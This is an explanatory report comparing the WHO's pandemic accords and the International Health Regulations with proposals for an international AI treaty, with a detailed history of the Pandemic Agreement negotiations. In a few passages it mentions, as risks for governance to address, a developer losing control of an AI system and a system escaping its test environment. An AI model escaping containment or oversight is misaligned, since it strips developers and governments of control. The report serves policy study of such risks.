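# The WHO Pandemic Agreement and the 2024 International Health Regulations Amendments as Models for an AI Treaty

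## What are the two pandemic accords, and how does the WHO make binding rules?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. After COVID-19, its member states negotiated two binding accords in parallel. One is a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR), the WHO's existing rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health threats that cross borders. The other is the Pandemic Agreement, a new treaty on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO member states, adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024 and the Agreement on 20 May 2025. As of December 2026, the amendments are in force for most countries, but the Agreement is not yet open for signature.

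That gap exists partly because the WHO's founding treaty has separate procedures for regulations and treaties, and the two accords went through different ones. The procedures also matter to people who look to the WHO for a model for a treaty on advanced AI.

### Three kinds of rule

Sixty-one states signed WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), which came into force in 1948. It divides the organization into the Assembly, where every member has delegates, an Executive Board of 34 people, and a Secretariat under a Director-General whom the Assembly appoints. The Assembly has the power to adopt rules for states, and it can do so in three forms.

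Under Article 19, the Assembly can adopt conventions or agreements on any matter within the WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote. A convention binds a member only once that member accepts it under its own constitutional procedures, which in many countries means a vote in parliament. Members are free to refuse, but Article 20 requires each one to take some action on acceptance within eighteen months of adoption and tell the Director-General what it did. A member that has not accepted by then must give its reasons. Before the Pandemic Agreement, the Assembly had used Article 19 once, for the tobacco control convention of 2003.

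Articles 21 and 22 cover regulations, which follow an opt-out rule. Once the Assembly has adopted a regulation and given due notice of it, the regulation comes into force for every member except those that reject it or enter reservations before a deadline. (A reservation is a statement by which a state accepts a text but excludes or changes part of it for itself.) A government that does nothing is therefore bound by a regulation, whereas it would stay outside a convention.

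The WHO can use this unusual power only on a short list of subjects. Article 21 allows regulations on quarantine and other procedures to stop the international spread of disease, on the naming of diseases and causes of death, on diagnostic standards, on the safety, purity and potency of medical products in international trade, and on how companies advertise and label those products. Anything else has to go through Article 19. The limits of the list are open to argument. The 2024 amendments, for instance, added a mechanism for coordinating finance to the IHR, which is only loosely related to quarantine. The original mandate for the pandemic treaty was to negotiate an instrument for adoption under Article 19 "or under other provisions" of the Constitution, according to the adopting resolution (WHO, 2025). Member states chose Article 19, which has the slower procedure.

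Finally, Article 23 lets the Assembly make recommendations on any matter within the WHO's competence. These are not binding, though a state that disregards one may face criticism.

### How the International Health Regulations work

The Assembly has used its power to regulate mainly for the IHR. They began as the International Sanitary Regulations of 1951, which replaced older sanitary conventions, and took their present name in 1969. The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, convinced governments that the old model was obsolete, and in 2005 the Assembly rewrote the whole text. The 2005 version covers any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its origin. By the end of 2025 the IHR had 197 states parties, more than the WHO has members.

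The binding duties in the IHR mostly concern what a state does at home and what it tells others. Each state must build and maintain "core capacities", meaning the laboratories, surveillance systems, trained staff and emergency plans it needs to detect and respond to an outbreak. It must also keep an office that the WHO can reach at any hour.

To decide whether to report a health event to the WHO, national officials answer four questions annexed to the Regulations. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must then keep sending the information it has, including laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken.

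The WHO may act on reports from sources other than a government's notification, but it must first put them to the government concerned, which has 24 hours to reply and send the information it has. The IHR call this exchange "verification", meaning that the state itself confirms the status of an event on its territory. In arms control, the same word means checking by inspection, monitoring or technical means that a state does what it promised, without relying on its word. The WHO can offer to help assess the event on site. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states.

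The best-known part of the IHR is the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. The text defines this as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The decision belongs to the Director-General. The procedure has several steps:

- The Director-General forms a preliminary view and consults the state where the event is happening.
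- If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee which measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the question of whether there is an emergency goes to the committee as well.
- The committee consists of experts whom the Director-General picks from a standing roster, and it should include at least one whom the affected state has nominated. That state may present its case, but it may not have the meeting postponed in order to do so.
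- The committee gives its views, and the Director-General makes the final determination.

The committee is therefore advisory. The Director-General must consider its advice along with the scientific evidence, the information from the affected state and the risk to health and international traffic, but may decide against the committee's advice. The affected state cannot veto the decision. This is a considerable power for an international civil servant, since a declaration can cost the state a good deal in trade and tourism.

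After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which have much weaker legal force. The IHR define them as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless renewed. They may advise governments to screen travellers, quarantine contacts or refuse entry to people from affected areas, or advise that no special measures are needed. Their non-binding status is consistent with the WHO Constitution, under which only the Assembly can adopt binding regulations and each state has a period in which to refuse them. A binding instruction issued by one official within days of an outbreak would leave no time for states to refuse.

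The Regulations also allow a government to adopt stricter measures than the WHO recommends, provided the measures are based on scientific principles and the available evidence and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. A government that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than a day, must explain its reasons to the WHO, which may ask it to reconsider. So although states are legally required to report an outbreak, they still make most decisions about how to respond to it.

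### Where the two accords stand

The 2024 amendments revise this system without replacing it. Among other things, they add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states to support implementation. Because they amend a regulation, the opt-out rule applied. The Director-General notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024, and states had ten months to reject them or enter reservations. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected them. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, twelve months after the notification. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy organization of developing countries, maintains that the changes give the WHO no new powers. That is a fair description of its power over governments, because although the Director-General can now declare a pandemic emergency, the declaration follows the same procedure as before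 and still leads only to recommendations.

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty of 35 articles. It is much like a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves detailed ones to later protocols or annexes. It covers subjects including finance, a global supply network for health products and the sharing of pathogens. Article 22 of the text that WHO published denies the Secretariat any authority to change national law or policy, or to require states to ban travellers, mandate vaccination or impose lockdowns. The Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus, after what WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) describes as more than three years of intensive negotiation. It did so without the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), under which countries would share pathogen samples and genetic data and receive a share of the resulting vaccines,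 tests and drugs. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* attributes the omission to the technical and legal complexity of the subject.

The annex is still unfinished. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). A special session could take up the annex sooner, but Buder reports that people close to the talks thought this unlikely. The latest official statement, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (13 November 2026), still gives May 2027 as the target.

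### From adoption to entry into force

A treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone, and public discussion of the Pandemic Agreement sometimes confuses them. Lambert (2026) covered the delay for the American broadcaster NPR in September 2026, under the headline *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* The agreement is in limbo, but contrary to the headline, no country has signed it.

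**Adoption** settles a treaty's wording. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, except for its annex, on 20 May 2025. Adoption created no duties under the treaty, and the resolution recognizes each state's prerogative to consider the Agreement under its own constitution. But the Assembly urged states to follow the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurred before the treaty was in force.

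**Signature** is a government's formal expression of support for a treaty's text. Because the Agreement also requires ratification, signing it does not commit a state to carry out its provisions. Under the general law of treaties, however, a state that signs must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Article 31 allows the Agreement to open for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex and then set the dates. Morich, in *Pandemic Agreement on Hold*, calls this "an uncommon feature in international law". Many treaties open for signature with details left to a later protocol.

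**Ratification** is a state's formal consent to be bound, usually after approval at home. A state that misses the period for signature can join later by accession, which has the same effect. Neither is possible yet, because countries need a finished annex before they can sign and ratify, as WHO (2026) confirmed in May. Article 20 of the WHO Constitution gives states eighteen months to act on a new convention. If that period runs from the adoption of the main text, it expired on 20 November 2026, before any government could accept the Agreement. Arguably, though, it should start only with the annex, since the Agreement treats its annexes as an integral part of itself.

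**Entry into force** is the moment a treaty begins to bind the states that have accepted it. The Pandemic Agreement enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth state deposits its ratification or an equivalent document with the UN Secretary-General. Sixty is less than a third of the WHO's membership, so the treaty could start without most WHO members. For a state that joins later, it takes effect thirty days after that state's own deposit. There is no deadline for reaching sixty, so even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, when the Agreement enters into force will depend on how quickly national governments and parliaments act.

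### Why the accords interest people who want an AI treaty

An AI treaty here means a binding agreement between states on the development or use of advanced AI, aimed at reducing catastrophic risk. Few publications compare such a treaty with the pandemic accords, but the accords' appeal as models is clear from their texts. They are recent, and they concern a danger that can begin in one country and reach the rest within weeks. Almost every government helped make at least one of them. The IHR also have working provisions that an AI treaty would probably need: a duty to report a dangerous event within a day, an official who can raise the alarm over the objections of the state concerned, and a way to update the rules without waiting for every parliament to ratify.

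## Which AI proposals use the WHO or its rules as a model, and what do they borrow?

Few AI proposals cite the WHO, and those that do rely on its older rules. Two publications from 2025 and 2026 use the IHR as a precedent, and one of them also cites the WHO's tobacco convention. A third mentions the WHO only in general terms, and a fourth mentions infectious diseases in its subtitle. The first three cite neither the 2024 amendments nor the Pandemic Agreement. AI proposals have hardly used the new accords so far, so anyone who presents them as a model for an AI treaty has to argue from their texts.

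AI proposals modeled on the WHO or its rules borrow anything from the general idea of a global agency to a specific list of reportable diseases. Treaty drafts aimed at catastrophic AI risk mostly borrow from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons instead.

### A universal agency for AI

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Jianyun Huang, an international lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argued for such a body in *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Huang's version would be based on a treaty and would harmonize safety standards for civilian AI, monitor whether states comply and help developing countries obtain the technology. Huang mentions the WHO once, arguing that AI needs its own organization just "as the international community created the World Health Organization for global health" and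 another agency for nuclear safety.

Huang draws the design itself from bodies other than the WHO. Inspections follow those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Technical standards follow the practice of the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications, and shared research facilities follow CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Leaving the WHO out of the design makes sense for an organization meant to monitor compliance, because the WHO can investigate an outbreak on site only if the government agrees.

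In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, an essay for TIME magazine, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) cite the control of disease and nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can manage a global danger. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The subtitle reads "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, we have governed global risks before," but it does not mention the WHO or a particular health rule that AI governance should copy.

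Robinson has linked the two subjects before, as chair of The Elders, a group of former political leaders. In a 2023 statement, the group cited a warning, signed by AI industry leaders, that AI is a societal-scale risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 Robinson repeated the group's request for an international AI safety body in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. The same year, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter that asked world leaders for "an equitable pandemic treaty" and for global governance of AI. The letter is unusual in mentioning the pandemic treaty, but it lists the treaty and AI governance as separate demands and does not suggest using either as a model for the other.

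*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025), by Judit Bayer in Budapest, calls for a body whose single task would be to prevent AI catastrophes. It compares four existing bodies: the IAEA, the World Trade Organization, the organization that manages internet domain names, and an engineers' association that sets technical standards. The WHO is not among them, although Bayer wants a rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board that could meet within hours, which is close to what the IHR already provide for outbreaks. Unlike the WHO, the new organization would also have direct power over companies. It would license the software interfaces through which customers reach powerful models, and it could withdraw the licence of anyone who broke its rules.

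The United Nations has so far set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance rather than a new agency. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, with helping to bring about both. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, brings governments together with researchers and civil society. Neither can adopt binding rules as the World Health Assembly can, and neither has an official who can declare an emergency.

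### The emergency power

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, makes the most specific and most doubtful use of the WHO. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the expert group behind the document, which is dated November 2025 and came out as a preprint a year later. The group recommends that countries explore a global AI platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. The platform would coordinate governments, set standards and have some authority to oversee how states carry them out.

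An appendix pairs each problem in AI governance with a proposed mechanism and an international precedent. For an extreme risk that no country could manage alone, the group proposes rapid joint action by several countries, for example by "suspending risky experiments, halting model deployment, freezing financial flows." It cites the IHR Emergency Committee as the precedent.

The Emergency Committee cannot do any of those things. It only advises the Director-General, whose recommendations to states are not binding. Nothing in the IHR lets the WHO order a laboratory to stop an experiment, take a company's product off the market or block a payment. An AI body with only the powers of the Emergency Committee and the Director-General could announce that a model was dangerous and advise governments to halt its deployment. The model would stay in use unless the government with authority over the developer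 had the legal power to stop it and used that power.

An AI committee would also have different evidence. The Emergency Committee meets after an outbreak has begun and can look at case counts and laboratory results. A committee that wanted to halt an AI deployment in time would have to rely on tests of a model that might not yet have harmed anyone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that researchers consider such testing an immature science. It cites the British government's AI testing institute, which holds that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A company or country that stood to lose from a halt would therefore have many grounds to dispute the test results.

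A more generous reading of the appendix is that the World Internet Conference may want to borrow the speed of the Emergency Committee procedure but not its legal force. The appendix lists only the words "rapid emergency response" beside its reference to the committee, and elsewhere the group cautions that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models." On that reading the precedent is a good one, because an AI body could use the standing roster of experts, the short deadlines and the lack of a veto for the affected state.

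Even so, the main text of the document overstates the IHR when it says they provide a binding framework that covers "emergency quarantine, and resource allocation." The WHO can recommend quarantine, but only governments can order it. The 2005 rules also gave the WHO no authority to decide who gets scarce vaccines or equipment. Governments negotiated the Pandemic Agreement partly because of that gap, but the Agreement is not in force.

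Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that could supply the missing legal force by having states promise in advance to act on an expert finding. National AI safety institutes, working as an international network, would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If they found an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure that development paused. As in the IHR, experts would assess the danger and governments would act on it, but the governments would already have accepted a duty to act, which no state has done under the IHR.

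### The duty to notify

Notification is a better candidate for borrowing because the IHR make it binding. The World Internet Conference cites the WHO's epidemic reporting system as a precedent for an AI early-warning network. Companies and research institutions would have to carry out standardized risk assessments and share relevant information when they develop models or allocate computing power.

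Under the IHR, states must notify the WHO of outbreaks, which they learn about from their own hospitals and laboratories. Many of these are public, and national law usually requires the rest to report certain diseases. In AI, private developers may know about a dangerous capability or a security breach well before any government does. An AI treaty modelled on the IHR would therefore need national laws that make companies report to their governments, as well as an international duty on governments to pass the reports on. The IHR offer a pattern for the international duty, but the national laws would depend on each country's legislature. States that host no major developer would have little to report.

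AI researchers have also copied a shortcut in the IHR quite closely. For four diseases (smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype), officials skip the usual four questions and notify the WHO of even a single case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses this "always notify" list as the pattern for one step in a procedure that decides whether an AI incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would go straight to the highest level before anyone had confirmed any harm: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the developer's control, and a developer losing control of a system. Gomez and colleagues reason that a developer can see such an event but not the harm that follows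 elsewhere, and that by the time the harm occurs it may be too late to intervene. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, mostly require a report only once harm has occurred. When Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through their procedure, it escalated a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign immediately but discarded an alleged plot involving the poison ricin. Their triggers are harder to verify than the diseases on the WHO list, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox but there is no agreed test for loss of control. They also found that gaps in definitions and data cause the triggers to miss some incidents.

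A duty of this kind can also come from nuclear law. For warnings about the most advanced AI models, the World Internet Conference cites the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. That convention is arguably a closer parallel than the health rules, since a nuclear accident, like a failure at an AI company, happens at a known facility with a known operator.

### The treaty process

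The WHO's way of making rules has attracted the least interest. None of the proposals above mentions the opt-out rule for regulations. The World Internet Conference lists the tobacco convention among the WHO's core frameworks but takes no procedure from it. It refers instead to the UN climate convention for the gradual build-up of binding obligations.

The framework convention has supporters in AI governance, though they did not get the idea from the WHO. Huang recommends one, followed by protocols, so that obligations can grow as states come to agree, and notes that the IAEA's statute took years to conclude and that its members often reach deadlock. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas also favour a framework convention. They warn that it could be too broad, and advise drafters to list the protocols at the outset with a timetable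 for negotiating each one. The Pandemic Agreement, which they do not discuss, shows that this advice may not keep negotiations on schedule. Its negotiators named the missing annex in the treaty and set a date for it, but missed that date.

The lack of interest in the opt-out rule is more surprising, because AI treaties would need frequent revision. Most drafts in the review regulate models by the computing power used to train them, and the right limit changes as training becomes more efficient. One draft has states meet at least once a year to review the limit. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI regulation, think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. The WHO's opt-out rule avoids the wait for national ratification, but the 2024 amendments still needed a year's notice. The rule might suit changes to an AI treaty's main duties, but it would be too slow for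 a technical limit, which Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set.

### Why treaty drafts prefer arms control

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that nuclear models dominate the proposals that deal with catastrophic risk and international security. Hatz bases this claim on two broader surveys of AI proposals. The paper's own sample of 43 works cannot show how popular the nuclear model is compared with others, because Hatz searched specifically for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The drafts that Scholefield and colleagues examine fit the same pattern. Several would set up an international agency or commission to control the training of powerful models, and the review cites the IAEA as an existing example of such a body. It also cites the inspections of the OPCW, which can send inspectors to a country when another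 member suspects it of cheating. The review does not discuss the WHO.

One reason for this preference is mistrust between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would cap the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until development can continue safely. Because the two countries do not trust each other, the plan relies on verification. Scholefield and colleagues also suggest inspections by an international institution, partly to reduce suspicion between states. The IHR would offer little reassurance, because verification under them consists of a request to the government concerned.

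The drafts also rely on a physical bottleneck. Training the most powerful models requires large numbers of specialized chips, and the supply chain for those chips is concentrated. Hatz reports that several proposals treat chips much as nuclear agreements treat fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb. Infectious disease has no such bottleneck. A new virus can appear almost anywhere, which is why the IHR call for laboratories and surveillance in every country. It is unclear how long the AI bottleneck will last. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that verification may become harder if computing power spreads to more people. In that case, the IHR's practice of building surveillance in every country would look more relevant to AI than it does now.

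The two models also differ in which countries have to take part. Scholefield and colleagues consider the United States and China essential to an effective treaty, and Scher and colleagues describe a coalition that the same two countries would lead. The WHO aims for universal membership because an outbreak in any country can threaten the rest. An AI treaty could start without most countries if nearly all dangerous training took place in two of them, but it would need more members once others caught up.

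Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organizations can design regulations. This is an argument for acting early, and they draw on the arms control tradition. The role of private laboratories also exposes a weakness in the nuclear comparison, because governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies are building the most advanced AI.

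Other critics have made the same point. Hatz lists their main objections to the nuclear analogy: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private actors do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is developing quickly and unpredictably. Bayer also considers the IAEA comparison only partly valid because AI development is decentralized and fast. Some of these objections are weaker against a health model, because pathogen research has many peaceful uses and takes place in many laboratories, and health officials are used to acting before the science is settled.

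Hatz answers the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two fields differ, and that people can learn as much from a policy that failed as from one that worked. One such failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is among the 43 works, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. AI negotiators can learn from the pandemic accords in the same way, whether or not anyone wants to copy them.

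The choice between the two models depends largely on what governments want. Governments don't want epidemics. A government may want to hide one to protect trade and tourism, but it still wants the epidemic to end and has reason to welcome outside help. With advanced AI, the danger comes from the very systems that governments and companies are trying to build. Health-style rules therefore suit AI accidents that the developer also wants contained, such as the theft of a model or a system escaping its test environment. They are poorly suited to a state that has decided to train a forbidden system in secret, which is what arms control inspections are for. A treaty could use each model for a different job. The World Internet Conference proposal, which uses the WHO more than any of the others, does this in its appendix, citing the IHR for reporting and emergency response and the IAEA for checking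 whether states comply.

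## Why did the Pandemic Agreement take more than three years to negotiate?

The Assembly opened the talks in December 2021 and adopted the Agreement in May 2025, almost three and a half years later. Most of that time was planned, since governments had originally set a deadline of May 2024. They missed it by a year and would have missed it by more if they had not postponed the PABS annex.

The delay came partly from how the WHO negotiates and partly from what governments were bargaining over. An AI treaty might avoid the first set of causes by using another forum. The accounts below do not discuss AI, so each comparison with AI is an inference.

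### From the leaders' call to the missed deadline

On 30 March 2021, Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, joined 24 national leaders in calling for a pandemic treaty in *COVID-19 shows why united action is needed* (Michel and Ghebreyesus, 2021). The signatories included the leaders of Britain, France, Germany, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. China, the United States and Russia had not joined, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global leaders unite in calling for new pandemic treaty*.

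By November the United States was among 114 co-sponsors of a draft decision to start talks. Countries negotiated intensely for two weeks before agreeing on the decision, according to *WHO member countries agree on a pathway* (2021) by Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that follows intellectual property. The Assembly adopted the decision on 1 December 2021, at only the second special session in the WHO's history.

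The World Health Assembly's decision *The World Together* (2021) created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Body, open to every member state. It had to first meet by 1 March 2022 and deliver a text to the Assembly in May 2024. A Bureau of six officers, one from each WHO region, ran the talks and proposed texts. Two of the officers were co-chairs and four were vice-chairs.

The zero draft, an early version of the whole treaty, is dated 1 February 2023. The Bureau's next text, dated 22 May 2023, gave two or three alternative versions of the most disputed provisions. A negotiating text followed in October. The Bureau issued a revised draft on 13 March 2024, and a WHO (2024) copy from two weeks later contains delegations' bracketed additions. Another proposal followed on 22 April.

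The Intergovernmental Negotiating Body (INB) missed its 10 May deadline and kept meeting. In the last week, a third of the draft, which ran to more than 300 pages, still lacked consensus or had not been discussed, according to Think Global Health, a health policy website. On 24 May the co-chairs conceded that they would not have a treaty ready for the Assembly. In their report to the Assembly, published by WHO, they wrote that the INB "did not reach consensus on the text."

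### The final text and the vote

The Assembly extended the talks, and in July 2024 Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, replaced Roland Driece of the Netherlands as co-chair, alongside Precious Matsoso of South Africa. Matsoso later counted 13 formal rounds, many of them extended (Cullinan, 2025, *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support*).

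The thirteenth round of negotiations, the first without an American delegation, began in February 2025 and resumed on 7 April. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025), delegates negotiated for more than 24 hours without a break and stopped at about nine on the morning of Saturday 12 April, with only technology transfer unresolved. They met again on Tuesday 15 April and agreed on the full text at about two the next morning.

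The Agreement then went to Committee A, one of the Assembly's main committees, on 19 May. Most delegations expected to approve it by consensus, which in UN practice means that nobody formally objects or asks for a vote, even if some countries don't favour the text. But Slovakia asked for a vote. Its delegation called the text "legally incomplete" because the annex was missing, and its prime minister said that it violated national sovereignty.

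The committee approved the resolution by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Third World Network's *WHO* (2025) reports that 46 countries were absent and that 83 votes were enough to pass it. That is two thirds of the 124 votes cast, so abstentions did not count. Slovakia and four other EU members abstained, although the EU had been one of the strongest advocates of a quick conclusion. Poland had not finished its domestic review, and Iran objected that the text contained no binding commitments on technology. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Egypt among the abstainers where Third World Network lists Guatemala.

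Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* explains that the committee vote decided only whether to send the resolution to the plenary, the full session that takes the Assembly's formal decisions. In the plenary on 20 May, no state pressed for a second vote, and the Assembly's president declared the resolution adopted almost at once. The Agreement therefore passed by a vote in committee and by consensus in plenary. The states that had abstained in committee did not block the consensus, though they had not necessarily changed their minds.

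### Consensus among some 190 states

Article 19 of the WHO Constitution requires only a two-thirds majority to adopt a treaty, but governments listed consensus among the negotiating body's working principles when they created it. Consensus made practical sense because a majority could outvote the countries with large pharmaceutical industries but could not force them to ratify, and a treaty about sharing vaccines would achieve little without the countries that make them.

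*A New Pandemic Agreement*, by Emmanuelle Cousin and Ricardo Matute in The Global Observatory, describes how negotiating by consensus worked day to day. Delegates first spent a long time on procedure, such as how to record each state's proposals. In the full sessions, they repeated fixed positions and addressed the Bureau more than one another. The sessions were closed to the public, but officials at home could follow them online, which made some delegates more rigid.

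Cousin and Matute credit informal meetings with restoring some movement to the negotiations. They have a stake in this claim, since Cousin managed the programme of retreats that the International Peace Institute, a think tank, held for delegates. But Juliana Tenorio Quintero, a negotiator from Colombia, also said delegates discovered only "right at the end of the two years" that informal talks were the key, according to Health Policy Watch's *Mistrust, Trump and Multilateralism*. She also described the treaty as "like five agreements in one" and said delegates had little experience of writing global health treaties.

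The need for consensus cannot fully explain the delay, because the same governments finished the IHR amendments by June 2024. They were revising an existing text for the amendments but had to draft the Pandemic Agreement from scratch.

The number of states in an AI negotiation would depend on the forum. Talks open to every UN member would probably run into the same difficulty. A coalition led by the United States and China, which some treaty drafts propose, would involve far fewer governments, though either country could still block a deal by refusing to join. AI negotiators would also have no equivalent of the WHO's constitution, its secretariat or the IHR to build on, so they could easily spend as long on procedure.

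### Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed

The negotiating body worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". In the September 2024 draft from WHO, green marked text with initial agreement, yellow marked text on which positions were converging, and text without colour had no convergence. Even green text was provisional, so a delegation could reopen a settled point while any other point remained open.

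At the last round of negotiations, one state disputed the article on "One Health", an approach to preventing pandemics that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. According to a chapter by Matute in Greenup and colleagues, the state proposed deleting the whole article and opposed a definition that delegates had already agreed on.

Matute also shows why so many issues stayed unresolved for so long. Developed countries wanted strong duties to prevent outbreaks, but many developing countries worried about the cost. Developing countries, in turn, made the demands on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Observers had a strong impression that each side was using one subject as a bargaining chip for the other. In April 2025, Fleur Davies of Australia, a vice-chair, offered a package on prevention and One Health. Developing countries accepted it, and delegates approved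 both articles together.

The rule lets a government make a concession early and take it back if the other side later offers nothing in return. But it also means that all the other subjects have to wait for the one that takes longest to settle.

An AI treaty that combined safety limits with access to chips or models would encourage the same linkage. Negotiators could reduce this linkage by limiting the treaty to a single subject, such as reporting serious incidents. But a narrow treaty would offer less to states that see no benefit in the main obligation, and some of them might not join.

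### Vaccines and mistrust

The most important division was between rich and poor countries, and it began during the pandemic. In 2021 Tedros and other leaders wrote to the G20 group of large economies that high-income countries had administered 133 doses of COVID-19 vaccine per 100 people, while low-income countries had administered four. Most large manufacturers refused to share their patents and know-how. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend some of its intellectual property rules. Its members took nearly two years to reach a decision, which mostly restated existing rights and did not cover manufacturing know-how.

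Developing countries therefore wanted binding commitments in the new treaty. In spring 2024 the African Group asked for a guarantee of 20 per cent of pandemic products. Under the final text, manufacturers that take part in the PABS system give the WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. South Africa, speaking for the African states, called this "a positive first step" but said they had hoped for more.

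COVID-19 also affected how delegates reacted to one another's proposals. Amprou told a meeting in Geneva in 2025 that a proposal could arouse suspicion "not because of the content but because of the delegation" that made it. Quintero attributed the mistrust to the failure to get vaccines to developing countries in time.

A universal AI treaty would probably divide states in a similar way, because few countries have companies that can build the most advanced models. A treaty among only those few countries would avoid much of this argument but face a different kind of mistrust, between military and commercial rivals.

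### How the technology-transfer clause changed

Technology transfer here means giving other manufacturers the rights and practical knowledge to make a vaccine, test or drug. The article on it was the last that negotiators agreed on. The table compares the zero draft, as reproduced in *Thematic Text Comparison* (Hosseinalipour and Morich, 2023), with the text of 16 April 2025 (WHO, 2025).

| Subject | Zero draft, February 2023 | Final text, April 2025 |
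|---|---|---|
| Suspending patents and similar rights in a pandemic | States take "appropriate measures to support time-bound waivers" | States cooperate, "as appropriate", on time-bound measures they have agreed to in other organizations |
| Royalties | States encourage patent holders to waive or manage royalties, and require it, as appropriate, of those that received public money | States encourage patent holders to forgo royalties or charge reasonable ones |
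| Passing on know-how | States promote transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | States promote transfer "as mutually agreed" |
| Existing exceptions in WTO law | States make full use of them | States reaffirm their right to use them and respect their use by others |

The biggest loss for developing countries was the commitment to support waivers. The Bureau's text of May 2023 still included it, but only as one of two options, the other being that states would urge companies to grant royalty-free licences on agreed terms. By 2025 the commitment covered only measures that states had already accepted elsewhere, so it added almost nothing. Negotiators also removed the requirement on publicly funded patent holders from the article. A weaker version remains in the article on research, which requires each state to have a policy on including access conditions in the research grants it funds.

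The provision on know-how changed least, yet disagreement over it nearly ended the talks. Transfer had depended on agreed terms since the zero draft. In the last hours, the European Union, pressed by Germany, tried to define it as "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms", as the lawyer Ellen 't Hoen recounts in Greenup and colleagues. Developing countries feared that this would weaken rights they already had. WTO law lets a government license a patent without the owner's consent in some circumstances, and a later treaty that called all transfer voluntary could make such licences harder to defend.

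The compromise was a footnote that defines "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", without prejudice to states' rights and obligations under other agreements. Germany did not get the word "voluntary", but "willingly undertaken" means much the same. Developing countries got the without-prejudice clause, which protects their existing rights. Neither side gained a new power to obtain know-how from a company that refuses to share it. Ramakrishnan concludes in *No assurance of technology transfer during pandemic outbreaks* that the Agreement does not secure technology when countries need it most. 't Hoen is a little more positive because the treaty sets up a regular process for reviewing the subject.

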